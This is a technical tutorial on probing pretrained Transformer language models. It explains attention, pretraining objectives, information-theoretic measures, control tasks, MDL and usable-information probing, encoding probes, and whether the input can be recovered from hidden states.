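# Probing pretrained encoders and decoders: what they encode and what they use

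## What are pretrained encoders and decoders, and what is a probe?

A pretrained language model is a neural network that has learned to predict text from a large unlabelled corpus, before anyone trains it for a particular job. The network turns each piece of its input into a long list of numbers. A probe is a test of what information those numbers contain, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, done without changing the network. Researchers use probes because the network's design, which engineers know exactly, does not explain how the trained network gets its results. López-Otal, Gracia and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic Interpretability of Transformer-based Language Models*, reviewed 160 studies that look for grammar and meaning inside such models.

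### One sentence through a Transformer

Almost all of these models are Transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. BERT, a model built at Google (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. The sentence "The dogs near the gate bark" becomes six tokens, because each word is common enough to count as one.

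The model then looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. The vector has 512 numbers in the original Transformer and 768 in the smaller version of BERT. At this stage "bark" has the same embedding whether it means a noise or the outside of a tree. The model adds a second vector that marks the token's position, because the next operation ignores word order.

That operation is self-attention, and it lets information move between positions. The model multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update "bark", it takes the dot product of the query for "bark" with the key of every token in the sentence, divides by the square root of the key's length $d_k$, and applies the softmax function, which turns any list of scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The result is the weighted sum of the values:

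$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

If only two tokens mattered, and "dogs" scored 2 while "gate" scored 0, the weights would be $e^2/(e^2+1) \approx 0.88$ and $0.12$, so the update to "bark" would come mostly from "dogs". Each layer of the original Transformer runs eight of these computations, called attention heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices.

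A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately. Both steps add their result to the incoming vector instead of overwriting it, and together they make up one layer. The original encoder has 6 layers and the smaller BERT has 12. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state, or representation. Not counting the marker tokens that BERT adds, the six-word sentence produces 72 hidden states of 768 numbers each, which probes take as input.

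To make a prediction, the model multiplies a hidden state from the last layer by the unembedding matrix, or readout, which has a row for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, or logit. A final softmax converts the scores into probabilities, called the output distribution.

### Encoders, decoders and cross-attention

Encoders and decoders differ mainly in which positions each position can attend to. In an encoder, every position can attend to every other, so in "The dogs near the gate bark", the hidden state for "dogs" can carry information about "bark". A decoder blocks attention to later positions by setting their scores to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights zero. Its hidden state at "gate" therefore depends only on "The dogs near the gate". This restriction lets a decoder generate text by repeatedly predicting the next token and appending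 it. Devlin and colleagues gave the smaller BERT, an encoder, the same size as OpenAI's first GPT, a decoder, and describe the two architectures as nearly identical apart from the attention mask.

BERT is an encoder-only model and GPT a decoder-only one. Encoder-decoder models, such as the original Transformer, have both parts. To translate the example into German, the encoder processes the whole English sentence, and the decoder produces "Die Hunde am Tor bellen" token by token. The decoder draws on the encoder's output through cross-attention, which uses the same formula as self-attention, except that the queries come from the decoder and the keys and values come from the encoder's output. When the decoder is about to produce "bellen", it compares its current query with the keys of the six encoder outputs and takes in a weighted sum of their values. In BART, an encoder-decoder model from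 Facebook (Lewis, Liu and colleagues, 2019), every decoder layer applies cross-attention to the encoder's final layer. The decoder receives information about the source text only through cross-attention, so an experimenter can measure how much it depends on the encoder's outputs by blocking or altering them.

Decoder-only models now dominate, but *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that, after instruction tuning, encoder-decoders of up to about 8 billion parameters matched or beat them on various tasks and ran more efficiently. Encoders are still used for classification and search. *Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) reports that users downloaded the smaller BERT 90 million times in March 2025 alone. Weller and colleagues also trained pairs of models on the same data with the same recipe, changing only the attention pattern and the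 prediction task. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, an encoder with 400 million parameters beat a decoder with 1 billion, even after the decoder had received 50 billion tokens of further encoder-style training, so later training evidently does not easily undo the effects of a model's initial training.

### What the models learn to predict

The prediction task used in pretraining is called the pretraining objective. For decoders, it is usually next-token prediction. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) illustrates the task with "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully ...", where "blue" or "green" is a likely continuation and "refrigerator" is not. Training adjusts the weights to give more probability to the token that actually came next. It does this by lowering the negative log-likelihood, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that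 the model gave to that token.

Next-token prediction would not work for an encoder, because attention in both directions would let the model see the token it has to predict. BERT therefore learns by masked-token prediction. Devlin and colleagues select 15% of the tokens at random and train the model to predict the originals from the context on both sides. Of the 150 targets in 1,000 tokens, a mask symbol replaces about 120, a random token replaces about 15, and about 15 stay unchanged. They use this mixture because the mask symbol never appears in ordinary use, so a model trained to predict only at mask symbols would be poorly prepared for real text.

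Denoising is the usual objective for an encoder-decoder. The trainer corrupts a sentence $x$ into $x'$, the encoder processes $x'$, and the decoder has to reconstruct all of $x$. Baziotis, Titov and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Unsupervised Pretraining Objectives for Machine Translation*, compare several kinds of corruption:

- Masking leaves gaps: "The ___ near the gate ___".
- Replacing puts in plausible substitutes, which a second model proposes: "The cats near the gate sleep".
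- Shuffling moves words a limited distance: "dogs The near gate the bark".

Lewis and colleagues add others for BART, such as deleting tokens without a trace, or replacing a whole span with a single mask symbol so that the model must also work out how many words are missing. Whatever the noise, the loss has the same form. For a sentence of $N$ tokens, with $h(x')$ for the encoder's outputs, it is

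$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} -\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t},\, h(x'))$$

The decoder predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens $x_{<t}$ and the encoder's representation of the corrupted sentence. The loss measures only how good the prediction is, so it does not determine how much the decoder relies on each source. Lewis and colleagues note that if the corruption destroys everything in the sentence, the model is just a next-token predictor.

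### Entropy, perplexity and mutual information

Negative log-likelihood is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. A correct token with probability 1/2 adds 1 bit, and one with probability 1/4 adds 2 bits. Many papers use natural logarithms and report nats instead; 2 bits are about 1.39 nats.

Negative log-likelihood requires knowing the right answer. Entropy, which Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, introduced, does not. It is the average of $-\log_2 p$ over a whole distribution, weighted by the probabilities themselves:

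$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

A uniform choice among four words has an entropy of 2 bits. If the probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the entropy falls to 1.75 bits. The entropy of a decoder's output distribution measures how spread out the prediction is, not whether it is right. Suppose a model gives "barks" a probability of 0.97 after "The dogs near the gate" and gives "bark" and two other words 0.01 each. The entropy is only about 0.24 bits, but the correct word, "bark", has a surprisal of −log₂ 0.01, or about 6.6 bits.

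Perplexity is 2 raised to the average negative log-likelihood per token, in bits, which converts that average into a number of equally likely options. A model that always spreads its probability evenly over four words, one of them correct, has a perplexity of 4. Taylor and McCoy, in *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, point out that perplexity depends on the tokenizer. For a passage with a total negative log-likelihood of 12 bits, splitting the text into 6 tokens gives a perplexity of 4, and splitting it into 12 gives a perplexity of 2.

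The mutual information between $X$ and $Y$, $I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$, is how much the entropy of $X$ falls on average when we learn $Y$. If a word is equally likely to be any of two nouns and two verbs, learning its part of speech narrows the options from four to two. Entropy falls from 2 bits to 1, so the word and its part of speech share 1 bit.

### A probe for part of speech

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether BERT's eighth layer holds information about part of speech. The starting point is a set of sentences in which linguists have labelled every word. The researcher runs these through BERT, leaves its weights frozen, and saves the layer-8 hidden state $h$ for each word (averaging, say, where a word consists of several tokens). The probe itself is a linear classifier. For each category $c$ it computes a score

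$$s_c = w_c \cdot h + b_c$$

and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts only $w_c$ and $b_c$. The researcher then measures accuracy on sentences that the classifier has not met.

*Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories* (2023) uses 17 categories for this task. With 768 numbers per hidden state, such a probe has 17 × 769 = 13,073 parameters to fit, compared with 110 million in BERT. Freezing the pretrained model confines all new learning to this small classifier. Because the classifier is linear, it can only draw flat boundaries through the space of hidden states, so it has little capacity to learn grammar on its own. If it labels "bark" a verb in the example and a noun in "The bark of the oak is rough", the two hidden states must differ along a direction associated with part of speech. The embedding of "bark" is the same in both sentences, so it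 could not have supplied that difference.

Belinkov (2021) explains in *Probing Classifiers* that training a probe amounts to estimating the mutual information between hidden states and a property. Researchers disagree about how to interpret the resulting accuracy, partly because, as *Beyond Decodability* (2026) explains, a probe may recognise individual words and get their usual category as a by-product. They still use probes regularly. For *Every Part Has Its Role* (2026), researchers fitted probes for nouns, verbs and adjectives at nine depths of a language model and found that ordinary further training raised accuracy at the deepest one by about 1.5 percentage points.

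Some researchers use "probe" more broadly. Baziotis and colleagues, for example, apply it to a series of tests of both what their pretrained models encode and what those models use.

### Encoded, extractable, used

Information is encoded if some function, however complicated, could recover it from the hidden states. It is extractable if a specified, limited class of probes, such as linear classifiers, can recover it. It is used if changing it inside the model changes the model's output.

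Saying that hidden states encode a property is a weak claim. If they preserve the entire sentence, they encode everything that can be worked out from it, including its part-of-speech tags and how many times the letter "e" occurs. Saying that a property is extractable is a stronger claim, and it always requires naming the class of probes. Saying that the model uses the property is a causal claim, which a probe's accuracy on frozen hidden states cannot establish.

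In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) give a clear example of information that a model encodes but does not use. They studied Pythia-6.9B, an open decoder-only model whose developers published snapshots from throughout its training. The test used prompts such as "The keys to the cabinet", where the correct next word is "are" and the tempting wrong one is "is". At training step 512, about 0.4% of the way through, a linear probe on the final hidden state identified the subject as singular or plural almost perfectly, but the model's own choice between the two verb forms was at chance. Because singular and plural subjects were equally common in the test, chance accuracy means that the model's choice was statistically independent of the correct answer. The hidden state therefore encoded whether the subject was singular or plural, but this information did not affect which verb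 form the model favored.

The probe can find any direction that separates singular from plural, whereas the model can compare "are" with "is" only along the difference between those two words' rows in its readout. At step 512, that difference did not yet line up with the direction that encoded grammatical number. He and colleagues also applied the readouts from other intermediate snapshots to the same hidden states, and even the best performed at chance.

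The gap in Pythia occurs very early in training, and He and colleagues report that the model's output catches up later on several tasks. But similar gaps also appear when trained models make errors. In an experiment in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a model had to report one of about fifty candidate values. When it gave the wrong value, a linear probe on the last layer still recovered the right one 73.9% of the time, compared with about 2% by chance.

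Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) write in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* that information must be extractable from a model's hidden states for the model to use it, but that the model may not use everything that is extractable. Some function must be able to extract the information, but that function need not be linear, because the model's own later layers are nonlinear. A linear probe can therefore miss information that the model uses.

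The three claims need different kinds of evidence. Mathematical proofs that different inputs never share the same hidden states, and successful reconstructions of the input, are evidence about what a model encodes. Trained classifiers test what is extractable, though a failed one shows only that its class of functions did not find the property with the training data it had. To test whether a model uses a property, researchers have to intervene by erasing it from the hidden states or blocking some of the encoder's outputs, then measure the effect on the predictions. Behavioural tests give partial evidence of use. If a model succeeds at a task that requires knowing the subject's number, it uses number somewhere, but the test does not show where. The entropy of an output distribution describes how concentrated a prediction is, and a related measure on hidden states describes how evenly they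 spread over different directions, but neither identifies a property that the model encodes or uses.

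## What does a probe's score measure?

Suppose a probe labels parts of speech with 97% accuracy. The model may have worked out each word's part of speech and stored it in the hidden state. Or the probe may have learned the task itself, by recognising each word and memorising its usual tag. As Hewitt and Liang point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), if the hidden states preserve the whole input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them.

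### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang also train a probe on meaningless labels to find out how much it could achieve by memorising. Their control task uses the same sentences and the same set of tags, but assigns each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stays the same in every sentence. "Bark" might always be tagged as an adverb, and "gate" as a preposition. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so the probe has to recognise each word and remember its tag, and it can only guess at words missing from its training data. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

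Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model that uses recurrent networks instead of attention. ELMo has a layer of word embeddings that ignore context (layer 0) and two layers above it that combine each word with its surroundings. On layer 1, with 45 possible tags, three probes had nearly the same accuracy but very different selectivity:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
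|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The 1,000-unit probe can memorise so well that its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about what ELMo encodes. Cutting the probe to 10 units removed much of that capacity with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not help, although it was then the most popular way to restrain a probe. However, a control task measures how much a probe can memorise, not how much it did memorise while learning the real tags. Low selectivity therefore does not show whether the hidden states encode the property.

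Researchers still use control tasks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents them as the baseline for probe accuracy. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts them to check for a different shortcut. Its probes predict whether a hidden state taken from a model's written-out reasoning will lead to the right answer when patched into another run. States from earlier positions in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. They scored the probes by area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

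In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) object to choosing probes by selectivity. They note that a lookup table with no learned parameters solves the control task as well as anything can, so choosing probes for high selectivity means choosing probes that are bad at memorising. They see no reason to penalise memorisation, since people also learn much of their language by memory.

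The other objection is to the assumption that only the probe can learn random tags. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that gets part-of-speech tags from the model through a prompt, without a separate classifier. The method reached 74.48% on random tags, about 20 points below its score on real ones. That would make it the least selective method in the comparison, although another test in the same paper suggested the opposite. A random tag depends only on the word, so any hidden state that identifies the word also encodes its tag, and some of the accuracy on random tags comes from the hidden states.

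### From a probe's loss to mutual information

Accuracy only counts how often the probe's top choice is right. Its loss, the average negative log-likelihood on new examples, has an exact relation to mutual information. Let $Y$ be the property, $R$ the hidden state, $p(y \mid r)$ the true probability of each label given the hidden state, and $q(y \mid r)$ the probability that the probe gives it. Multiplying and dividing by $p$ inside the logarithm splits the loss in two:

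$$\mathbb{E}[-\log_2 q(Y \mid R)] = \mathbb{E}[-\log_2 p(Y \mid R)] + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{p(Y \mid R)}{q(Y \mid R)}\right]$$

The term with only $p$ is the conditional entropy $H(Y \mid R)$, which equals $H(Y) - I(Y;R)$. The term with the ratio is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the probe's distribution from the true one. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the probe's probabilities are exactly right. So:

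$$\text{loss} = H(Y) - I(Y;R) + \mathbb{E}_R\big[\mathrm{KL}(p(\cdot \mid R)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid R))\big]$$

Since the divergence cannot be negative, $I(Y;R)$ is at least $H(Y)$ minus the loss. If a property has an entropy of 2 bits and a probe has a loss of 0.5 bits, the hidden states hold at least 1.5 bits about the property. If a stronger probe lowers the loss to 0.3 bits, the bound rises to 1.7 bits, although the hidden states have not changed. The loss must be measured on examples the probe was not trained on, because a probe can reach an arbitrarily low training loss by memorising.

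Pimentel and colleagues applied this to a multilingual version of BERT. For English, the 16 part-of-speech tags had an entropy of 3.61 bits, and the best of 50 probes had a loss of 0.23 bits. The hidden states therefore held at least 3.38 bits of information about the tags, or 94% of their entropy.

The decomposition also shows why layers are hard to compare, since the loss gives only the sum of the two terms. If a probe has a lower loss on layer 5 than on layer 9, layer 5 may hold more information about the property, or the probe may fit the true distribution better there.

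### The data-processing argument

Pimentel and colleagues used this relation to argue that much of probing rests on a mistake. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Probing is meant to find out how much information hidden states carry about a property, and the natural measure of that is mutual information.
2. Every probe gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and the probe with the lowest loss gives the tightest bound. Researchers should therefore use the strongest probe they can train, however complex it is.
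3. A model computes its hidden states from the sentence alone. According to the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, computation cannot add information, so the hidden states hold no more about the property than the sentence does.
4. If different sentences always give different hidden states, some function turns the hidden states back into the sentence. Applying the inequality to that function shows that the hidden states hold no less than the sentence either.

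On this view, a probe that learns the task has found information that was in the hidden states, so it makes no sense to ask whether the hidden states encode a property or the probe has learned the task. But a perfect probe would then give the same result for every layer of every network that preserves its input, including an untrained one. The result would depend only on the language, for example on how far an English word's part of speech depends on its context. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) gives the extreme case of a code that assigns each sentence its own whole number. This code has exactly as much mutual information with any property as BERT's hidden states do.

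Pimentel and colleagues use a counting argument to support the claim that encoding a sentence as a vector loses no information. There are only countably many sentences but uncountably many vectors, so the probability that two sentences get the same vector should be essentially zero. The argument falls short of a proof because a trained network's outputs are not random draws, but researchers have since proved versions of the claim for some Transformers.

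The mathematics is sound, but Hewitt and colleagues reject the premise that probing should measure mutual information. An encrypted document has the same mutual information with its topic as the readable original, because the definition places no limit on the work allowed to break the cipher. Yet the readable version is more useful, so decrypting the document accomplishes something. If a model similarly makes grammatical information easier to extract, mutual information won't reflect the improvement.

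The experiments by Pimentel and colleagues also show how far real probes are from perfect ones. They compared BERT with fastText, a set of word vectors that ignore context, in 11 languages. In theory, BERT's hidden states contain at least as much information about part of speech as fastText's vectors, since the hidden state for a word also determines which word it is. But in six of the languages the estimated amount was lower for BERT, by 0.13 bits in Turkish, because the probes had too little training data to learn to extract all the information in the hidden states. Even with the strongest available probes, the score depended on how easy the information was to extract.

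Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should study ease of extraction and define it properly, though they did not attempt a definition themselves. This is a reasonable goal for probing because, even if every layer holds the same information, probes can still show what form it takes in each layer and how much work is needed to extract it. Several definitions now exist, and they differ in what they treat as limited.

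### Counting bits: minimum description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure the length of a message that conveys the correct labels for a set of hidden states, in as few bits as possible, to a receiver who has only the hidden states. If the labels follow from the hidden states by a simple rule, a short message is enough. If the relation is arbitrary, the sender has to spell out a complicated rule or send most of the labels one by one.

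Their online code never sends the rule itself. Alice sends a first small block of labels at full price, which is $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ possible labels. She and Bob then train identical probes on that block. Alice uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block, so that a label to which the probe gave probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits. Both retrain on everything sent so far, and the process repeats. With $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$ marking the ends of the blocks and $q_i$ the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples, the total length is

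$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 q_i(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid r_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}})$$

Suppose Alice has to send the tags for eight words, and there are four possible tags. Without a probe, this takes 16 bits. With one, she sends the first two tags at 2 bits each (4 bits). The probe then gives each of the next two correct tags a probability of 1/2 (2 bits in total), and after retraining it gives each of the last four about 0.84 (1 bit in total). The total is 7 bits. A probe that learned more slowly, giving the correct tags probabilities of 1/4 and then 1/2 in those two stages, would need 12 bits, even if it ended up just as accurate after training on all eight words. The code length therefore depends on how quickly a probe learns, which final accuracy does not measure.

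Voita and Titov also used a variational code, which sends the probe's weights explicitly and counts the bits needed to do so. Training removes units that add more bits than they save, so the size of the remaining network shows how complicated the rule was. Starting from two hidden layers of about 1,000 units, the probe for real tags on ELMo's layer 2 kept 75 and 41 units, while the probe for random tags kept 308 and 481.

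Code length differs most clearly from accuracy on layer 0. A standard probe did better on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), since the embedding identifies the word but not its context. But the random tags took 302 kilobits to send, while the real ones took 173. Code length also separates trained networks from untrained ones. On another part-of-speech dataset, a probe on layer 1 was 97.8% accurate for ELMo and 95.7% for a copy with random weights above the embeddings, but the online code was about 50% longer for the random copy. Both findings fit the idea that training makes information easier to extract without adding any.

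Accuracy was also unstable. Layer 1 scored higher than layer 2 with one random seed (97.48% vs. 97.31%) but lower with another (97.38% vs. 97.48%). The code lengths for the two layers remained clearly different.

### Limiting the class of probes: usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, limit the reader instead. They choose a class $\mathcal{V}$ of allowed predictors, such as all linear classifiers, and define the remaining uncertainty as the lowest expected loss that any member of the class can approach:

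$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}[-\log_2 f[R](Y)]$$

Usable information, or $\mathcal{V}$-information, is how much the hidden states $R$ reduce uncertainty about $Y$: $I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R)$. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller class, the data-processing inequality no longer holds, so computation can create usable information.

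Suppose, for example, that a hidden state consists of two independent numbers, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the property is whether they match. Together the numbers determine whether they match, so the mutual information between the state and the property is 1 bit. But a linear probe can do no better than give both answers a probability of 1/2, which results in a loss of 1 bit, so the usable information for linear probes is zero. If the next layer multiplies the two numbers, the product is +1 exactly when they match, and a linear probe can now achieve a loss arbitrarily close to zero. The mutual information is still 1 bit, but the information usable by a linear probe has risen from 0 to 1 bit.

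With this measure, we can define a property as extractable by a class of probes exactly when its usable information for that class is above zero. Usable information is also easier to estimate than mutual information, which is very hard to estimate for vectors with hundreds of dimensions. Xu and colleagues prove that if the class is simple enough, the estimation error shrinks as the data grow, typically in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ examples. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses the same measure to compare representations.

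The hard part is choosing the class of probes. Hewitt and colleagues treat this choice as a hypothesis about how the model stores a property, and deliberately do not say which class is correct. Linear probes, for example, are only a rough stand-in for the model's later layers, which are nonlinear but have fixed weights.

### Subtracting a baseline: conditional probing

Neither a short code nor high usable information shows whether a probe has found part of speech itself or just the identity of the word. The common remedy is to run a second probe on context-free word embeddings and subtract its score. Hewitt and colleagues point out that the difference can be badly misleading. Suppose a layer encodes the part of speech only of ambiguous words, such as "bark". Most words are not ambiguous, so a probe on this layer would do worse than one on the embeddings, and the difference would be negative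 even though the layer contains exactly what the embeddings lack.

Their alternative, conditional probing, gives the embedding $B$ to both probes. One gets the embedding together with the hidden state, and the other gets the embedding together with a vector of zeros. The difference between their losses estimates

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to Y \mid B) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B, R)$$

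which is the usable information that the hidden state adds to the embedding. A layer no longer loses points for failing to repeat what the embedding already supplies.

In RoBERTa, a version of BERT with an improved training recipe, simple subtraction suggested that part-of-speech information decays in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the information already available in the embeddings decays, while what the model adds from context persists into deeper layers. For named entities and sentiment, the two methods gave the same trends.

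### Two layers in the opposite order

The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion. In the experiments by Voita and Titov on ELMo, the same type of probe, trained on the same part-of-speech data, gives these results for the two contextual layers:

| Measure | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on real tags | 97.5% | 97.3% | Layer 1 |
| Accuracy on random tags | 91.9% | 89.4% | |
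| Selectivity | 5.6 | 7.9 | Layer 2 |
| Online code for real tags | 96 kilobits | 115 kilobits | Layer 1 |

Hewitt and Liang had found the same reversal with a linear probe, whose selectivity was 26.0 on layer 1 and 31.4 on layer 2. They suggested that words are easier to recognise from layer 1, which is closer to the embeddings, and that a probe there relies more on word identity. Selectivity subtracts the score on random tags, so a layer can have higher selectivity just because words are harder to recognise from it. The online code length for real tags has nothing subtracted, so recognising a word shortens the code if it helps to predict the tag.

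Conditional probing can test this explanation, because it gives both probes the word. Hewitt and colleagues did this for ELMo, with a different corpus and linear probes. With simple subtraction, layer 1 had 0.20 bits of usable information about fine-grained part of speech and layer 2 had 0.16. After conditioning on the embeddings, the figures were 0.21 and 0.20. Most of layer 1's advantage therefore came from information already in the embeddings, as Hewitt and Liang had suspected, but there was no sign that layer 2 was better, so selectivity had exaggerated the case for layer 2.

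Even the two description-length codes do not always agree. Voita and Titov write that layer 2 is worse than layer 1 on all seven tasks in a further experiment. That is true of the variational code, but the online code was slightly shorter on layer 2 for named entities (26 kilobits against 27) and for relations between nouns (8.6 against 8.8). These differences are small enough to treat the two layers as tied on those two tasks.

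### Limiting the data: Bayesian mutual information

In a later paper, Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, drop the assumption of a perfect probe. They ask how much a learner can get out of the hidden states after seeing a particular dataset $d_N$ of $N$ labelled examples. The learner starts with prior beliefs and updates them on the data. Bayesian mutual information is the resulting difference between its loss without the hidden states and its loss with them:

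$$I_\theta(R \to Y \mid d_N) = H_\theta(Y \mid d_N) - H_\theta(Y \mid R, d_N)$$

Both terms are averages over the true distribution of examples, so a learner's false beliefs can increase its loss and make the measure negative. Suppose $X$ and $Y$ are independent coin flips, but the learner initially believes that they match with probability 2/3. Without seeing $X$, its loss in predicting $Y$ is 1 bit. Once it sees $X$, it gives the true outcome a probability of 2/3 half the time and 1/3 the other half. Its average loss rises to about 1.085 bits, so the information is about −0.085 bits.

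Pimentel and Cotterell trained probes on datasets ranging from a single example to a whole corpus. When the task was to label the grammatical relation between two English words, BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT gave negative information with little data, because the probes overfitted to their high-dimensional vectors. FastText's simpler vectors gave positive information from early on. With plenty of English data, ALBERT gave the most information.

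Bayesian mutual information is closely related to the online code, which adds up the learner's losses as the data come in. But a code gets longer as the dataset grows, so code lengths from datasets of different sizes are not comparable. With unlimited data, Bayesian mutual information converges to the usable information for the learner's class of probes, or to the full mutual information if that class includes the true distribution. In the latter case, every layer that preserves the input ends up with the same score, and these layers differ only in how quickly their scores rise as data are added. That speed depends on the prior as well as on the hidden states, so the measure still depends on the choice of learner.

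Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, go further and withhold the correct answers. They train a language model by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems but assign the rewards at random. They prove that the reward then carries no information about which answers are correct, so any improvement must draw on something else, such as abilities the model already had. One snapshot of OLMo-2, an open language model, rose from 13.5% accuracy to 80.0% in the best of 16 runs, but the average gain across the runs was 4.5 percentage points. Picking the best run also requires the correct answers, although that choice can convey at most 4 bits of information. The method answers the worry that a probe learns the task from its labels, but it changes the model's weights, so it measures what further training can bring out rather than what a frozen hidden state contains.

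### Reversing the direction: the encoding probe

All of these methods predict a property from hidden states, but their scores are hard to compare across properties because the tasks differ in difficulty. In wav2vec2, a Transformer for speech, a linear probe identified the speaker with 94.5% balanced accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer. This difference does not mean that the speaker matters more to the model's representations than the sounds do.

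*Beyond Decodability* introduces an encoding probe, which works in the opposite direction by reconstructing the hidden states from a list of known features. It uses ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights. The score is the unexplained variance, $1 - R^2$, where 0 means a perfect reconstruction and 1 means that the features explain nothing. The researchers then remove one group of features and fit the regression again. The rise in unexplained variance measures what that group contributes beyond all the others. If part-of-speech tags helped only because they correlate with particular words, removing them would make no difference as long as the word features stayed in.

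The researchers used about 180,000 subword tokens for BERT and 230,000 short slices of audio for each speech model. The features described the following:

- Syntax: part of speech, grammatical relation, and the word's position and depth in the sentence's parse tree.
- Words: a 100-number fastText vector for each word.
- Sound: 25 acoustic measurements, such as pitch and loudness, and the probability of each speech sound.
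- Speaker: the identity of the person reading.

In BERT, removing either the word vectors or the syntactic features increased the unexplained variance, and removing the word vectors increased it more. The same was true of the speech models, to a lesser degree. This is evidence against the idea that probes find syntax in hidden states only because it correlates with vocabulary. It is not conclusive, because a linear regression may not recover everything about a word from its fastText vector, and the syntactic features could be supplying some of the missing information.

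In the speech models, the two kinds of probe can give very different results, because a property can be easy to extract from a hidden state while accounting for only a tiny share of its variance. In the top layers of a copy of wav2vec2 further trained to identify speakers, the full set of features explained most of the variance, but without speaker identity they explained almost none. An ordinary probe could still recognise speech sounds in those layers with reasonable accuracy, although the sounds contributed almost nothing to the reconstruction. In the top layers of another copy, trained to transcribe speech, speaker identity was still detectable but accounted for very little of the variance.

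A group of features with more numbers can explain more variance, so comparisons between different groups need care. When the researchers compressed the word vectors from 100 numbers to 25, to match the acoustic measurements, the vectors' contribution in wav2vec2 fell to about 57% of its original size, and with 10 numbers it fell to 29%. This may explain part of the lead that words have over syntax. Comparing the same features across different models is safer, and the researchers found this way that words and syntax both contribute more after wav2vec2 has learned to transcribe speech. The share of variance also doesn't show whether the model uses a feature, since later layers may depend heavily on a direction in which the hidden states vary very little.

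## Can the input be recovered from the hidden states?

The argument that every layer holds the same information depends on different sentences never producing the same hidden states. Researchers have tested this by trying to recover the input from those states, at first one word at a time and later as a whole.

### Recovering a single word

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, call a hidden state identifiable if some function maps it back to the input token at the same position. (They also ask whether attention weights are identifiable, which is a separate question.) Their test first applies a learned map $g_l$, which turns the hidden state $e_i^l$ at position $i$ and layer $l$ into a guess at the input vector $x_i$. A lookup then picks whichever input vector from the same sentence lies nearest to the guess:

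$$\hat{c}_l(e_i^l) = \underset{x_j \,\in\, \text{sentence}}{\arg\min}\ \text{dist}\big(g_l(e_i^l),\, x_j\big)$$

The token identifiability rate is the percentage of tokens for which the lookup picks the right vector. For "bark" in "The dogs near the gate bark", the guess only has to be closer to "bark" than to the other five words. That is much easier than picking "bark" out of BERT's vocabulary of 30,000 tokens.

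Brunner and colleagues ran the smaller BERT on 408 examples from a corpus of paraphrases, 21,723 tokens in all. They trained the maps on 70% of the examples, used 15% to decide when to stop training, and tested on the remaining 15%. They repeated this for ten different splits. A random guess would be right about 2% of the time.

Even without a learned map, the hidden states stayed close to their own input vectors up to layer 4, after which the recovery rate fell steadily. With a linear map and cosine distance, which compares only the directions of two vectors, the lookup still recovered 93% of tokens at the last layer. A map with a hidden layer of 1,000 units did about equally well. Euclidean distance gave lower recovery rates, so Brunner and colleagues suspect that BERT stores a word's identity mostly in the direction of the hidden state.

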